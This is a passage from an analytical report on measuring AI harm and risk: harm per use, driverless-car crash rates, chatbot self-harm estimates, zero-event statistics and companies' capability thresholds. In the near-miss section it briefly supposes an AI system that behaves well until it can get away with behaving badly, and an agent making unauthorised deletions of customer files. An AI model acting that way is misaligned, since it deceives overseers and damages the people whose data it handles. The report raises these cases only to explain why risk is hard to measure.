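Even with a good denominator, a rate of harm per use doesn't show how much of the harm the AI caused. Some patients get worse under any treatment, so a hospital would have to compare AI-assisted care with ordinary care to find out. An average can also hide a group that fares badly, so Santoro wants hospitals to break their rates down by race, gender, insurance status and type of care.

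### A method for partial data

For most uses of AI, there is no full count of harms or of opportunities for harm. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to estimate trends without these counts. The analyst begins by writing a "monitoring question" with four parts: the subject (who or what is at risk), the opportunity (what exposes them), the risk event (the harm to count) and the timeframe. The question takes the form "Among [subjects] that [have this opportunity], how many [risk events] per [period]?" This requires the analyst to choose a denominator explicitly.

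The analyst then estimates total harm and total exposure in two successive periods, using the best evidence available. Tier 1 is direct measurement by an authoritative source, such as crash reports. Tier 2 combines partial sources, such as a census and a survey. Tier 3 is a plausible range given by experts. If the experts cannot agree, or if their range spans more than a factor of 100, the estimate falls to Tier 4 and the analyst declines to answer. The result is only as reliable as the weaker of the harm and exposure estimates.

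Trends are often easier to estimate than levels. If a source records one in ten harmful events in each of two years, its totals are a tenth of the true numbers, but the ratio between them is still correct. This holds only if the reporting rate stays the same, and the history of incident counts gives little reason to assume that it does.

Comparing the growth of harm with the growth of exposure shows whether harm per use has risen or fallen. Together, the two trends follow one of four trajectories.

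| Trajectory | Exposure | Harm per use | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalating | Rising | Rising | Investigate urgently, and possibly regulate |
| Mitigating | Rising | Falling | Keep monitoring in case safeguards fail |
| Concentrating | Falling | Rising | Protect the people still exposed |
| Receding | Falling | Falling | Continue current measures |

If the evidence does not establish the direction of either trend, the question is Unclassifiable. Mengesha and colleagues consider this a useful finding because it shows where regulators need better data.

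The analyst gives each estimate an uncertainty factor u, chosen so that there is a 95% chance the true value lies between the estimate divided by u and the estimate multiplied by u. A program then draws many random combinations of the four values and records how often each trajectory occurs. It also shifts weight to Unclassifiable when the direction of a trend differs between draws.

### Chatbots and self-harm

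The paper's main case is about people in the United States who seek support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The quantity of interest is the number of these conversations per year in which the chatbot encourages such thoughts or fails to discourage them.

No source counts the chatbot conversations that show signs of suicide risk, so Mengesha and colleagues estimated them at Tier 2. They took ChatGPT's published user numbers, assumed that 18% of users were American, and used ChatGPT's share of chatbot web traffic to scale the result up to all chatbots. This gave about 34 million weekly American users in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, reported in October 2025 that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The researchers applied this percentage to every chatbot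 and every month.

The estimate of the harmful share is based on OpenAI's own evaluations of how its models respond to difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. The estimated share of undesirable responses was about 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October to December.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed conversations | about 4 million | about 12 million | × 3 |
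| Harmful conversations | about 2.4 million | about 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Harm per use | 0.60 | 0.33 | × 0.56 |

By this estimate, each conversation became much safer, but the number of harmful conversations rose by about 1.6 million. The classifier gave a weight of 58.6% to Mitigating, 31.6% to Unclassifiable and 9.8% to Escalating.

The 58.6% is the weight left after the program moved some to Unclassifiable, so it is not the probability that harm per use fell. Without that adjustment, applying the paper's formula to its rounded estimates gives about an 82% chance that exposure rose while harm per use fell by more than about 5%, the threshold below which the method treats a change as flat. But with an uncertainty factor of 2 for harm and 1.5 for exposure, the change in harm per use could be anywhere from a fall of about 80% to a rise of about 70%.

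A bigger weakness is that the fall from 0.60 to 0.33 is OpenAI's reported improvement, averaged over the year and attributed to the whole industry. The researchers estimated harmful conversations by multiplying exposed conversations by the share of bad responses, so dividing harm by exposure just returns that share. Better data on the number of users would hardly affect these figures.

OpenAI had a commercial interest in these figures, which measure how its models handle "challenging" conversations that may not resemble ordinary ones. It published no results for models before GPT-4o, so the estimate for early 2024 is an extrapolation. Its models also differ in how much they deteriorate over long conversations, and several of the best-known suicides followed thousands of messages.

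Other companies may not have improved at the same pace. If all their chatbots had stayed at 60%, harm per use in 2025 would have been about 0.43 instead of 0.33, and there would have been about 5 million harmful conversations. The assumption that other companies kept pace is weakest for companion apps such as Character.AI, which are designed to agree with users and are popular with teenagers. Most of the publicised suicides involve teenagers.

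Independent incident data do not confirm that chatbots became safer per conversation. A language model searching the AI Incident Database found two matching incidents in 2024, both suicides, and twelve in 2025. Six of the twelve were individual cases of suicide, self-harm or suicidal thoughts, and the other six were safety tests and general reports. Individual cases therefore tripled, as did exposure. After the researchers removed duplicates and general articles, the OECD's monitor showed one person harmed in 2024 and four in 2025. These numbers are far too small to establish a trend, and they mostly measure injuries and deaths, whereas the estimate measures bad responses.

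Comparing whole years also hides what happened within 2025. On the paper's assumptions, harmful conversations rose from about 130,000 a month in January 2024 to roughly 600,000 in July 2025, then fell back to about 130,000 by December. Total harm was higher in 2025 than in 2024, but it was falling steeply by the end of 2025. If OpenAI's figures are right, the finding of "growing total harm" was out of date before the researchers calculated it. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses this kind of spike and reversal.

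### Driverless cars

The method suits cars best because companies must report crashes and miles driven are a natural measure of exposure. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration recorded 537 relevant incidents involving automated driving systems in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that these vehicles drove about 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025. Incidents therefore nearly doubled, but the rate fell from about 9.4 to 5.4 per million miles. The classifier assigned a weight of 91% to "Mitigating".

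Even this rate relies partly on guesswork about mileage. To estimate mileage for 2025, the researchers scaled up figures from Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, using two estimates of its share of the industry, 49% and 68%. Using each share alone gives 4.4 or 7.5 incidents per million miles. The rate falls either way, so the improvement seems real, though its size is uncertain.

Abraham and colleagues divided 39 incidents in the AI Incident Database by the 23.4 million autonomous miles that companies reported in California between December 2020 and November 2024, which gives 1.67 incidents per million miles. The rate trended down by 0.023 per million miles each month, but if the true rate had been flat, chance alone would produce a trend at least this strong about 27% of the time (p = 0.274). They suggest that growth in deployment, rather than growing danger, explains the incident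 counts. That may be right, but this trend is weak support for it because, although the mileage is precise, the rate rests on an average of fewer than ten incidents a year.

The evidence is much stronger on the separate question of whether driverless cars are safer than human drivers. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed analysis, covers 56.7 million miles with nobody behind the wheel. Its human benchmarks come from police-reported crashes and state records of miles driven. According to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*, the study found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries than with human drivers, 92% fewer crashes with pedestrians and 96% fewer crashes at intersections.

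According to later Waymo figures reported by EVwire, its cars had driven more than 220 million miles by March 2026 and had 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had. Waymo also publishes crash rates per million miles by city.

| Location | Waymo: serious-injury or fatal crashes per million miles | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| All locations | 0.01 | 0.21 |
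| Phoenix | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Los Angeles | 0.00 | 0.15 |
| San Francisco | 0.02 | 0.39 |

Such crashes are so rare that the result is based on about three of them, where human drivers would have had about 48. Even if there had been nine, the rate would still be about 80% below the benchmark. The choice of benchmark matters more than the small count, because human drivers in San Francisco have nearly four times as many serious crashes per mile as those in Phoenix. Comparing a fleet in one city with drivers in another would therefore be badly misleading.

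In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US insurers, released an outside check on Waymo's safety. Streetsblog USA (2026) reports that the institute found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile for Waymo than for human drivers. For crashes of all kinds, the rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and only 35% lower in San Francisco. Streetsblog cautions that the gap between cities may reflect inconsistencies in which crashes count as reportable to the police. If minor collisions between human drivers often go unrecorded in one city, humans there will look safer than they are.

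The company's results and the institute's agree, which makes the main finding hard to dismiss, at least for injuries and in the places where Waymo operates. The finding is only weak evidence about other companies' cars. Harm could also reasonably be measured per passenger journey instead of per mile. Taxis would compare less well with private cars on that measure, because they drive some of their miles empty.

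### Deepfakes and software popularity

Deepfakes have no standard unit of use comparable to miles driven for cars. Santoro lists several possible denominators, including the number of synthetic files, the number of people who see them and the number of situations in which one could do damage. Nobody records any of these, so Abraham and colleagues used the popularity of eight tools on GitHub instead. They measured popularity in "stars", which are roughly public bookmarks, and halved the weight of each star every 24 months to allow for tools going out of date.

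The paper links the March 2022 break in its corrected series to the release of two high-quality face-swapping tools, Roop and FaceFusion, but both appeared too late to explain it. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, dates Roop's GitHub page to 28 May 2023 and FaceFusion's to 17 August 2023, 14 and 17 months after the break. The paper's own appendix credits Roop with setting off a viral explosion in 2023. Another of the eight tools, faceswap, dates from December 2017, according to RepositoryStats' *deepfakes / faceswap*, more than four years before the break.

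The date of the break also changes with the researchers' settings. With different half-lives for the stars, it falls in September 2021 or February 2022. If the program is allowed to divide the series more finely, the only period of clearly raised risk begins in January 2023, about when the raw count surges. All these versions support the general finding that deepfake incidents moved from a low level to a higher one. They do not support the March 2022 date, and the claim that the correction would have given a year's warning depends on that date.

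GitHub stars are a poor measure of exposure because a programmer may star a tool once and never use it, while a fraudster may use it every day without starring it. Many people also make deepfakes with commercial apps that have no GitHub page. From February to September 2025, the database recorded 13.2 deepfake incidents a month, the highest level in the series, but the corrected risk was close to its historical average because the tools had gained so many stars. The paper leaves open whether the risk had really returned to normal or stars had simply grown faster than incidents, so a regulator could not safely relax because of that figure.

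### Deliberate attacks

Mengesha and colleagues had the most trouble with deliberate harms. Their method assumes that exposure builds up through recorded use, but attackers do not announce their attempts and victims rarely report failed ones.

A study of AI-enabled cyberattacks on financial firms with at least 1,000 employees shows how hard it is to find the right denominator, which in this case would be all attacks on these firms, including unsuccessful ones. The best available source was an annual survey by the telecommunications company Verizon, which recorded 117 data breaches at large financial firms in the year to October 2024 and 50 in the following year. Over the same period, breaches in the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300, and in most of these cases the firm's size was unknown. The apparent improvement among large firms could easily be noise.

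The survey was even less useful for estimating the denominator, the number of attempted attacks. At large firms, 87% of recorded incidents in the first year and 96% in the second ended in a breach, almost certainly because firms deal with failed attacks internally and never report them. A success rate calculated from these records would be close to 100% however good the defences were. The survey also does not separate attacks that used AI from those that did not. The researchers rated the question Unclassifiable.

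Fraud raises the same problem. The FBI received about 48,000 complaints of investment fraud in 2024 and 73,000 in 2025, but only about 4,400 of the 2025 complaints mentioned AI. Older surveys suggest that fewer than 5% of victims of mass-market fraud complain to a consumer body or the government. No one counts how many people see a fraudulent video and ignore it. The number of American adults who use the internet is known, about 249 million, but it has barely changed since 2023, so dividing complaints by it reproduces the trend in complaints. The classifier cannot use that number either, because it returns Unclassifiable when exposure is flat, even if the number of victims has doubled.

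Better records would solve only part of the problem, because attackers choose how many attempts to make, and that number is the denominator. Suppose a fraudster sends 1,000 carefully written messages and deceives 10 people. With AI, the fraudster sends 100,000 cheaper messages and deceives 100. Harm per attempt has fallen from 1% to 0.1%, so the method would label the trend Mitigating, even though there are ten times as many victims and defences may not have improved at all. For deliberate attacks, the number of victims in a fixed population is usually a better measure of the damage, and tests of the defences better show whether protection has improved.

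### When the total matters more

Harm per use is useful for a decision about a single use, but total harm matters more to those who deal with the consequences, such as a crisis line deciding how many counsellors to hire. When exposure triples, harm per use must fall by two-thirds to keep the total constant. In the self-harm case, it would have had to fall from 0.60 to 0.20. It fell to an estimated 0.33, a large improvement but not enough to keep the total from rising. Mengesha and colleagues warn that a trajectory does not show scale, so a Concentrating harm that affects many people may deserve attention before an Escalating one that affects few.

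The total can also mislead if it leaves out the harm that AI prevents. A driverless taxi often replaces a car with a human driver. If it crashes less per mile, injuries in the city can fall as driverless miles increase, even if more crashes involve driverless cars. It is harder to say what a conversation with a chatbot about suicide replaces. The alternative may have been calling a friend or a doctor, or telling no one. The estimate of 4 million harmful conversations does not include any lives that chatbots saved, so it is not enough to show whether their overall effect was good or bad.

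For a harm that society could not recover from, the relevant measure is the chance that it happens at least once. If each use carries a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster, 100 million uses carry about a 10% chance of at least one. If the risk per use halves but use grows tenfold, that chance rises to about 39%. Until a disaster happened, the recorded harm per use would be zero in both cases.

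## What the absence of disasters shows

A record with no disasters makes high rates of disaster implausible, but it does not prove that the risk is zero. The lowest rate it can rule out depends mainly on the length of the record, and for AI the record is short.

### The rule of three

Suppose each of n independent trials has the same probability p of ending in disaster. The chance that none of them does is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were large, a clean record would take remarkable luck, so statisticians usually reject any value of p that would produce one less than 5% of the time. The borderline value satisfies

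(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

This is the rule of three, which *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch et al., 1995) recommends to surgeons for any n above 30. A surgeon who has performed a new operation 100 times without a death can rule out only death rates above about 3%.

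For events that could happen at any moment, the calculation uses years instead of trials. If catastrophes occur independently at a rate of λ a year, the chance of t years without one is e^(−λt), and the upper bound on λ is 3/t. OpenAI released ChatGPT about four years ago. If nothing since then counts as an AI catastrophe, the record rules out only rates above 0.75 a year, or three catastrophes every four years.

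| True rate of catastrophe | Chance of four clean years | Clean years needed to exclude this rate |
|---|---|---|
| Three every 4 years | 5% | 4 |
| One every 2 years | 14% | 6 |
| One every 10 years | 67% | 30 |
| One every 100 years | 96% | 300 |

Most people would find a catastrophe every ten years intolerable, but at that rate four clean years would still be the likeliest outcome.

Counting uses instead of years gives a smaller bound but is not much more reassuring. After a billion uses without a disaster, the upper bound is three disasters per billion uses. If use doubles every year, next year will bring about as many uses as all previous years combined, so the absence of disasters so far is compatible with an expected three disasters next year.

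The bound is an upper limit on the risk, not a best estimate. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* criticises the rule of three as too pessimistic for comparing options. For example, a new treatment with no deaths among 100 patients has an upper bound of 3%, so it would look worse than an old treatment known to kill 1% of patients, merely because fewer people had tried it. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends a Bayesian calculation, which combines the absence of observed events with whatever else the analyst knows.

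AI's record is so short that the estimated rate of catastrophes depends mostly on what the analyst believed beforehand. Suppose one forecaster expects a catastrophe every 10 years and another every 100, and each gives that belief as much weight as having seen one catastrophe in that time. In the usual Bayesian model for event rates, four years without a catastrophe change the estimates to one every 14 years and one every 104. The gap between them shrinks only from a factor of 10 to a little over 7.

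### How far a car must drive

The lower the death rate to be matched, the longer a clean record has to be. In 2013 the United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. *Driving to Safety*, a report by Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, calculated how far driverless cars would have to go without killing anyone to show that their death rate was no higher. The answer is 275 million miles, which is 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

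Even that distance would show only that the cars were no worse than human drivers. If the cars' true death rate were 20% lower, an 80% chance of detecting the difference would require about 11 billion miles, or roughly 500 years of driving by the same fleet. At 5 billion miles, the chance would be 50%.

Kalra and Paddock conclude that test driving alone cannot establish how often driverless cars kill people. Large commercial fleets such as Waymo's have since made some of the required distances attainable. But a company can collect that much data only by putting the cars on the road, so the public bears the risk while it does so. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the cars injure people no more often than human drivers do. This is why the evidence on Waymo's injury crashes became convincing much sooner than evidence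 on deaths could.

### When the rate changes

All these calculations assume that the risk stays the same. Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, quotes the software-reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini, who points out that the RAND argument assumes neither the car nor the way people use it changes. The human benchmark also changes over time. The US had 1.73 road deaths per 100 million miles in 1994, a rate more than 50% higher than in 2013.

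AI models and the tasks people give them change much faster than cars do. If the rate of catastrophes varies, four years without one show only that the yearly rates add up to no more than about 3. A steady rate could therefore be no higher than about 0.75 a year. But a rate that doubled every year could have been 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.6, which also add up to 3, and it would reach 3.2 catastrophes next year.

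An analyst who uses only the current model's record avoids this problem but gets a loose bound. If the model came out six months ago, the bound is 3 divided by 0.5, or six catastrophes a year. Including older models' records tightens the bound, but requires assuming that the new model is about as safe as they were, which is what the analyst is trying to find out.

### Heavy-tailed losses

Even if we knew how often disasters happen, we would still need to know how bad they are. This is hard to estimate when losses are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few enormous events account for much of the total. If 999 of every 1,000 incidents cost $1 million each and the other costs $10 billion, the average loss is about $11 million. But a record of 100 incidents has about a 90% chance of including no $10 billion incident, and the average loss on record would then be $1 million, about an eleventh of the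 true average.

In a more realistic model, losses come in all sizes and follow a power law. The chance that a loss exceeds x is (m/x)^α, where m is the smallest loss and α sets how quickly large losses become rare. If α is 1.1, the largest 1% of losses account for about two-thirds of the average, but a record of 100 losses has a 37% chance of including none that large. If α is 1 or less, the theoretical average is infinite, and the recorded average tends to keep rising as the record grows.

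Millions of customers may depend on the same AI model, so a single fault could affect them all at once. This is a reason to expect heavy tails in AI losses, but the record is too short to measure α. A fall in the average recorded loss could therefore mean that AI has become safer, or only that no enormous loss has occurred yet.

### Catastrophes that leave no observers

Nobody would be left to record a disaster that killed everyone. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that people who estimate such risks from history will therefore underestimate them. The paper lists AI among the threats to human survival, but it mainly analyzes natural ones, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes.

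Let P be the probability of a catastrophe in some period and Q the probability that humanity survives it. People looking back know that humanity did survive. Given that fact, Bayes's theorem puts the probability that the catastrophe occurred at

PQ / (1 − P + PQ).

If P is 1/2 and Q is 1/10, the result is 1/11. Survivors would therefore find catastrophes in their past 5.5 times less often than the true probability implies. This factor grows without limit as Q approaches zero. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that history gives no grounds for confidence about events that would certainly cause extinction. They suggest using evidence that does not depend on human survival, such as telescope surveys of nearby asteroids.

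Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that this reasoning leaves out the evidence from survival. For any given value of P, survivors see unusually few catastrophes, but long survival is also evidence that P is low. He argues that the two effects cancel out.

A numerical example shows the cancellation. Suppose the chance of an eruption in each period is either 1/2 or 1/11, and each eruption has a 90% chance of killing everyone. Humanity has survived 11 periods with one eruption. Among survivors, a history with exactly one eruption is about 4 times as likely if the chance is 1/2, which is the effect that worries Ćirković and colleagues. But surviving all 11 periods is about 280 times as likely if the chance is 1/11. The combined evidence favours 1/11, the frequency in the record, by about 72 to 1.

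Thomas compares this to a man who tosses a coin to find out whether it is biased, while his dog sometimes barks when it lands heads. Once the man has counted the heads, he learns nothing more about the coin from the dog's silence. Unlike the survivors, though, the coin-tosser would exist whatever happened. Thomas answers this objection by imagining a Martian who watches the Earth from safety and has the same information about its history. He sees no reason for her estimate to differ from that of the people on Earth. His argument depends on contested views about how to reason from one's own existence, but it seems the stronger one, because an estimate should depend on the evidence people have, not on whether they could have had different evidence.

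The dispute makes little practical difference for AI. Even if Thomas is right, four years without extinction rule out only a rate above 0.75 a year, the same weak bound as for any other catastrophe, and they rule out even less if he is wrong.

### Heinrich's ratio

One reply is that small accidents and near misses can stand in for disasters, because they are much more common. The idea goes back to Herbert Heinrich, an American insurance engineer. In *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931), he estimated that out of 330 similar accidents to the same worker, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause a minor injury and 1 causes a major one. Safety managers came to draw this ratio as a triangle, and hoped that preventing the no-injury accidents at its base would also reduce the major injuries at its tip.

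Critics have attacked both the ratio and this use of it. The American safety engineer Fred Manuele pointed out that Heinrich's original case files are not available, so nobody can check how he arrived at the numbers. The ratio also differs between kinds of accident, since a fall from a roof is far more likely to kill than a cut finger. An average ratio does not show that preventing minor accidents prevents major ones, since giving factory workers better gloves reduces hand cuts but not boiler explosions.

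Counting near misses does not by itself tighten the upper bound on the rate of disasters. That rate is the rate of near misses multiplied by the escalation probability, which is the chance that a near miss becomes a disaster. Suppose there have been 300 near misses in four years and no disasters. By the rule of three, the escalation probability is at most 3/300, or 1%. At 75 near misses a year, the bound on disasters is therefore 0.75 a year, the same bound that four years without a disaster gives when near misses are ignored. Counting near misses tightens the bound only if the analyst knows the escalation probability from another source, such as tests of the safeguards that remain once the first one fails.

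### Texas City

Tracking the wrong small events can give a badly misleading picture of the risk of disaster, as an explosion at an oil refinery shows. On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a processing unit at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid escaped through a vent stack and formed a vapour cloud, which caught fire and exploded. The accident killed 15 people and injured 180, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007).

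BP tracked its injury rates, which had improved. CBS News reported that an independent panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, found that the company had mistaken this improvement for evidence of acceptable process safety. Process safety means preventing leaks, fires and explosions. Most of the injuries in BP's figures came from slips, falls and vehicle accidents, and precautions against those, such as holding a handrail, don't address problems like a faulty level gauge.

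The U.S. Chemical Safety Board describes more relevant warnings: the tower had overfilled on earlier occasions, a 2002 study had warned of a major accident at the site, and process safety had declined further in 2004. According to ISHN's *Report details safety shortcomings at BP refineries*, the Baker panel reported that BP had failed to learn from near misses at all five of its US refineries.

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the US workplace safety regulator, made a similar mistake by concentrating its inspections on sites with high injury rates. CBS News reported that the Chemical Safety Board found this drew attention away from rarer but catastrophic accidents. Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP* says that the regulator had carried out only one planned process-safety inspection at the Texas City refinery, in 1998, despite fatal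 accidents there between 1985 and 2005.

The Baker panel also warned against taking comfort from quiet years (BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, 2007). It described how people who have not seen an accident for a long time "can forget to be afraid", lose their sense of what the safety systems are for, let them deteriorate and come to accept departures from safe procedure. If so, a long period without accidents can itself raise the risk, and the rule of three, which assumes a constant risk, will not account for the increase.

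### When small events predict large ones

Small events predict large ones well when both have the same cause, and luck or a last safeguard decides how much damage follows. An overfilled tower that doesn't explode is a useful warning that another might. An AI agent that deletes one customer's files because it misread an instruction could delete a hospital's records for the same reason, so a rise in small unauthorised deletions is a reason to worry about large ones. But a chatbot inventing refund policies and a terrorist using a model to design a pathogen have no obvious common cause, so a developer could eliminate the invented policies without making the pathogen any less likely.

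Even when small events and disasters share a cause, the trend in small events is a reliable guide to disaster risk only while the probability of escalation stays the same. Suppose an agent makes 200 unauthorised deletions a year, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of becoming a disaster. The developer halves the number of deletions, but customers meanwhile give the agent access to more important systems, and the chance rises to 1 in 1,000. Expected disasters rise from 0.02 to 0.1 a year, even though near misses have halved. Anyone who reports near misses for AI agents should therefore also report what the agents had permission to change.

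Deliberate harm may give no such warning. A group planning one large attack has good reason to avoid smaller ones that would alert its target. Similarly, an AI system might behave well until it was capable enough to get away with behaving badly, a possibility that many safety researchers take seriously. A long period without near misses could therefore mean either that there is no threat or that the group or AI system has not yet acted.

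## Capability thresholds

Before releasing a new model, a developer can test what it can do, but has no record of harm to consult because nobody outside the company has used it yet. Most large AI companies have therefore set capability thresholds to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, found such thresholds in 9 of the 12 company policies it covered.

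### Compute, capability and risk

A regulator or company could also base its threshold on computing power or on risk itself. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) explains how the options differ.

A compute threshold is an amount of computation used in training. The EU's AI Act, for example, places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train. Developers can forecast this number before training begins, but it is a poor guide to danger. Better algorithms let developers build risky models with less computation, while some very large models may be harmless. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, therefore recommends compute thresholds only as a first filter for models that deserve a closer look.

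A capability threshold is a dangerous ability, such as helping a person with little training make a known biological weapon. Ability is more closely related to harm than computation is, and researchers can test for it. But a capability threshold doesn't measure how many people would misuse the model or how well prepared their targets are.

A risk threshold is a limit on the probability and severity of harm. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. British nuclear regulators regard a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year, and as broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. A risk threshold for AI might limit how much a model raises the chance of a cyberattack that does a given amount of damage. When Koessler and colleagues wrote in 2024, no frontier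 AI company appeared to have such a limit.

### One threshold, step by step

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds, High and Critical. A High capability makes existing routes to severe harm more dangerous, and a Critical capability could create unprecedented ones. GPT-6 Astra was the first model OpenAI classified as Critical, for its cybersecurity capabilities, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the company reached that classification.

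The process starts with a threat scenario, which describes a way that severe harm could occur. OpenAI considered two scenarios, one in which someone uses Astra to break into well-defended systems and one in which Astra does so without being asked.

The next step is to define the ability that would make the scenario possible. A model meets the Critical threshold if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention", or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

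In OpenAI's tests, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, so OpenAI built another test from 20 serious and more recently published flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. In assessments led by human experts, it also found new flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Its attack on the browser could run commands on a computer whose user had merely opened a file.

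On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical capability. On 1 September, after more tests, it concluded that Astra had crossed the threshold.

The last step is the required safeguard. A High model needs strong safeguards before release, and a Critical one needs them during development too. OpenAI isolated Astra's training and testing more strictly, monitored all its work with software tools, and trained it to refuse more harmful requests. It released Astra on 3 September but at first planned to let only a small group of testers use its advanced cyber abilities.

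The decision was a judgement, because the definition refers to "many" hardened systems without giving a number, and the results OpenAI published on 1 September describe only a few. Another tester with the same results could reasonably have reached a different conclusion.

### How the companies' thresholds compare

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have thresholds for biological weapons, which makes this the easiest area in which to compare them.

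| Threshold | Ability that crosses it |
|---|---|
| OpenAI: High | Gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat |
| OpenAI: Critical | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the engineering or synthesis of a threat without human intervention |
| Anthropic: CB-1 | Could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon |
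| Anthropic: CB-2 | Could functionally replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon |
| Google DeepMind: CBRN Uplift Level 1 | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |

OpenAI's High threshold is similar to Anthropic's CB-1, but their higher thresholds differ. A model that helped an expert design a new pathogen might be Critical for OpenAI but not meet CB-2, because it could not do the expert's job. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels, and its definition comes closest to a risk threshold because it refers to expected harm. OpenAI's baseline for measuring a model's help is the tools available in 2021, while Google DeepMind's is having no generative AI.

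The comparison is even harder in cybersecurity. The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the strongest cyber abilities of any model the company has released but does not assign them a level. Readers therefore cannot tell from the summary whether Mythos 5.1 would be Critical on OpenAI's scale.

Regulation does little to standardize companies' thresholds. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds, but lets each company choose its own. The EU's code of practice calls for measurable risk tiers, including at least one the model has not reached.

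### The declared crossings

Of the declarations below, those by OpenAI are the clearest crossings.

| Date | Model | Developer's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | OpenAI: High in biology |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI: High in cybersecurity |
| 1 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI: Critical in cybersecurity |
| 1 September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic: CB-1 but not CB-2 |
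| 22 September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic: CB-1 but not CB-2 |
| 30 September 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | Google: may be approaching Level 1 in cybersecurity and biology |

OpenAI made both High designations as a precaution, without having established that the models were High. Google's wording is even more cautious. According to its safety report, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google could not rule out that the model, without safeguards, was "approaching" the thresholds.

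Anthropic judged that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 in biology and chemistry. The *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that the model shared several weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the CB-2 threshold, and that these limited its ability to stand in for scarce experts. Anthropic held its earlier judgement that Mythos 5.1 was below CB-2 "with some uncertainty".

Since October, the pace of releases has put assessments under more time pressure. Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon two weeks after Argon and claimed a clear lead in cybersecurity, according to Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Carbon promises 'significant leap' in AI coding and cybersecurity*. OpenAI had taken longer than that, 25 days, to go from suspecting that Astra was Critical to deciding that it was. However, Google initially limited Carbon to selected cyber-defence companies, as it had with Argon.

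OpenAI has also proposed a different kind of threshold. In late November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for standards shared by all developers, under which a company would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of thresholds. The thresholds would rest mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If a model gives probability pᵢ to the word that actually comes next at each of N places in a text, its perplexity is

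exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ).

For two words with probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, the perplexity is 4, which means the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words. A lower perplexity is better.

Every company could report perplexity, but it measures general ability rather than dangerous capabilities, so OpenAI would use it alongside other tests. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report that draws on TechCrunch, says that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, considers the values hard to compare between companies. Perplexity also misses gains from having a model reason step by step. Outsiders cannot check the figures OpenAI has published, because they come from the company's internal code.

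### What a crossing shows

Crossing a capability threshold gives information about capability, which is one part of the hazard in the risk equation. OpenAI's announcement about Astra was evidence that the hazard had grown, but not that people were less safe, since exposure and vulnerability may have changed too.

Suppose a new model would multiply expected harm by k if nothing else changed, and new safeguards prevent a share s of that harm. The new risk is k(1 − s) times the old one, so risk does not rise as long as

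s ≥ 1 − 1/k.

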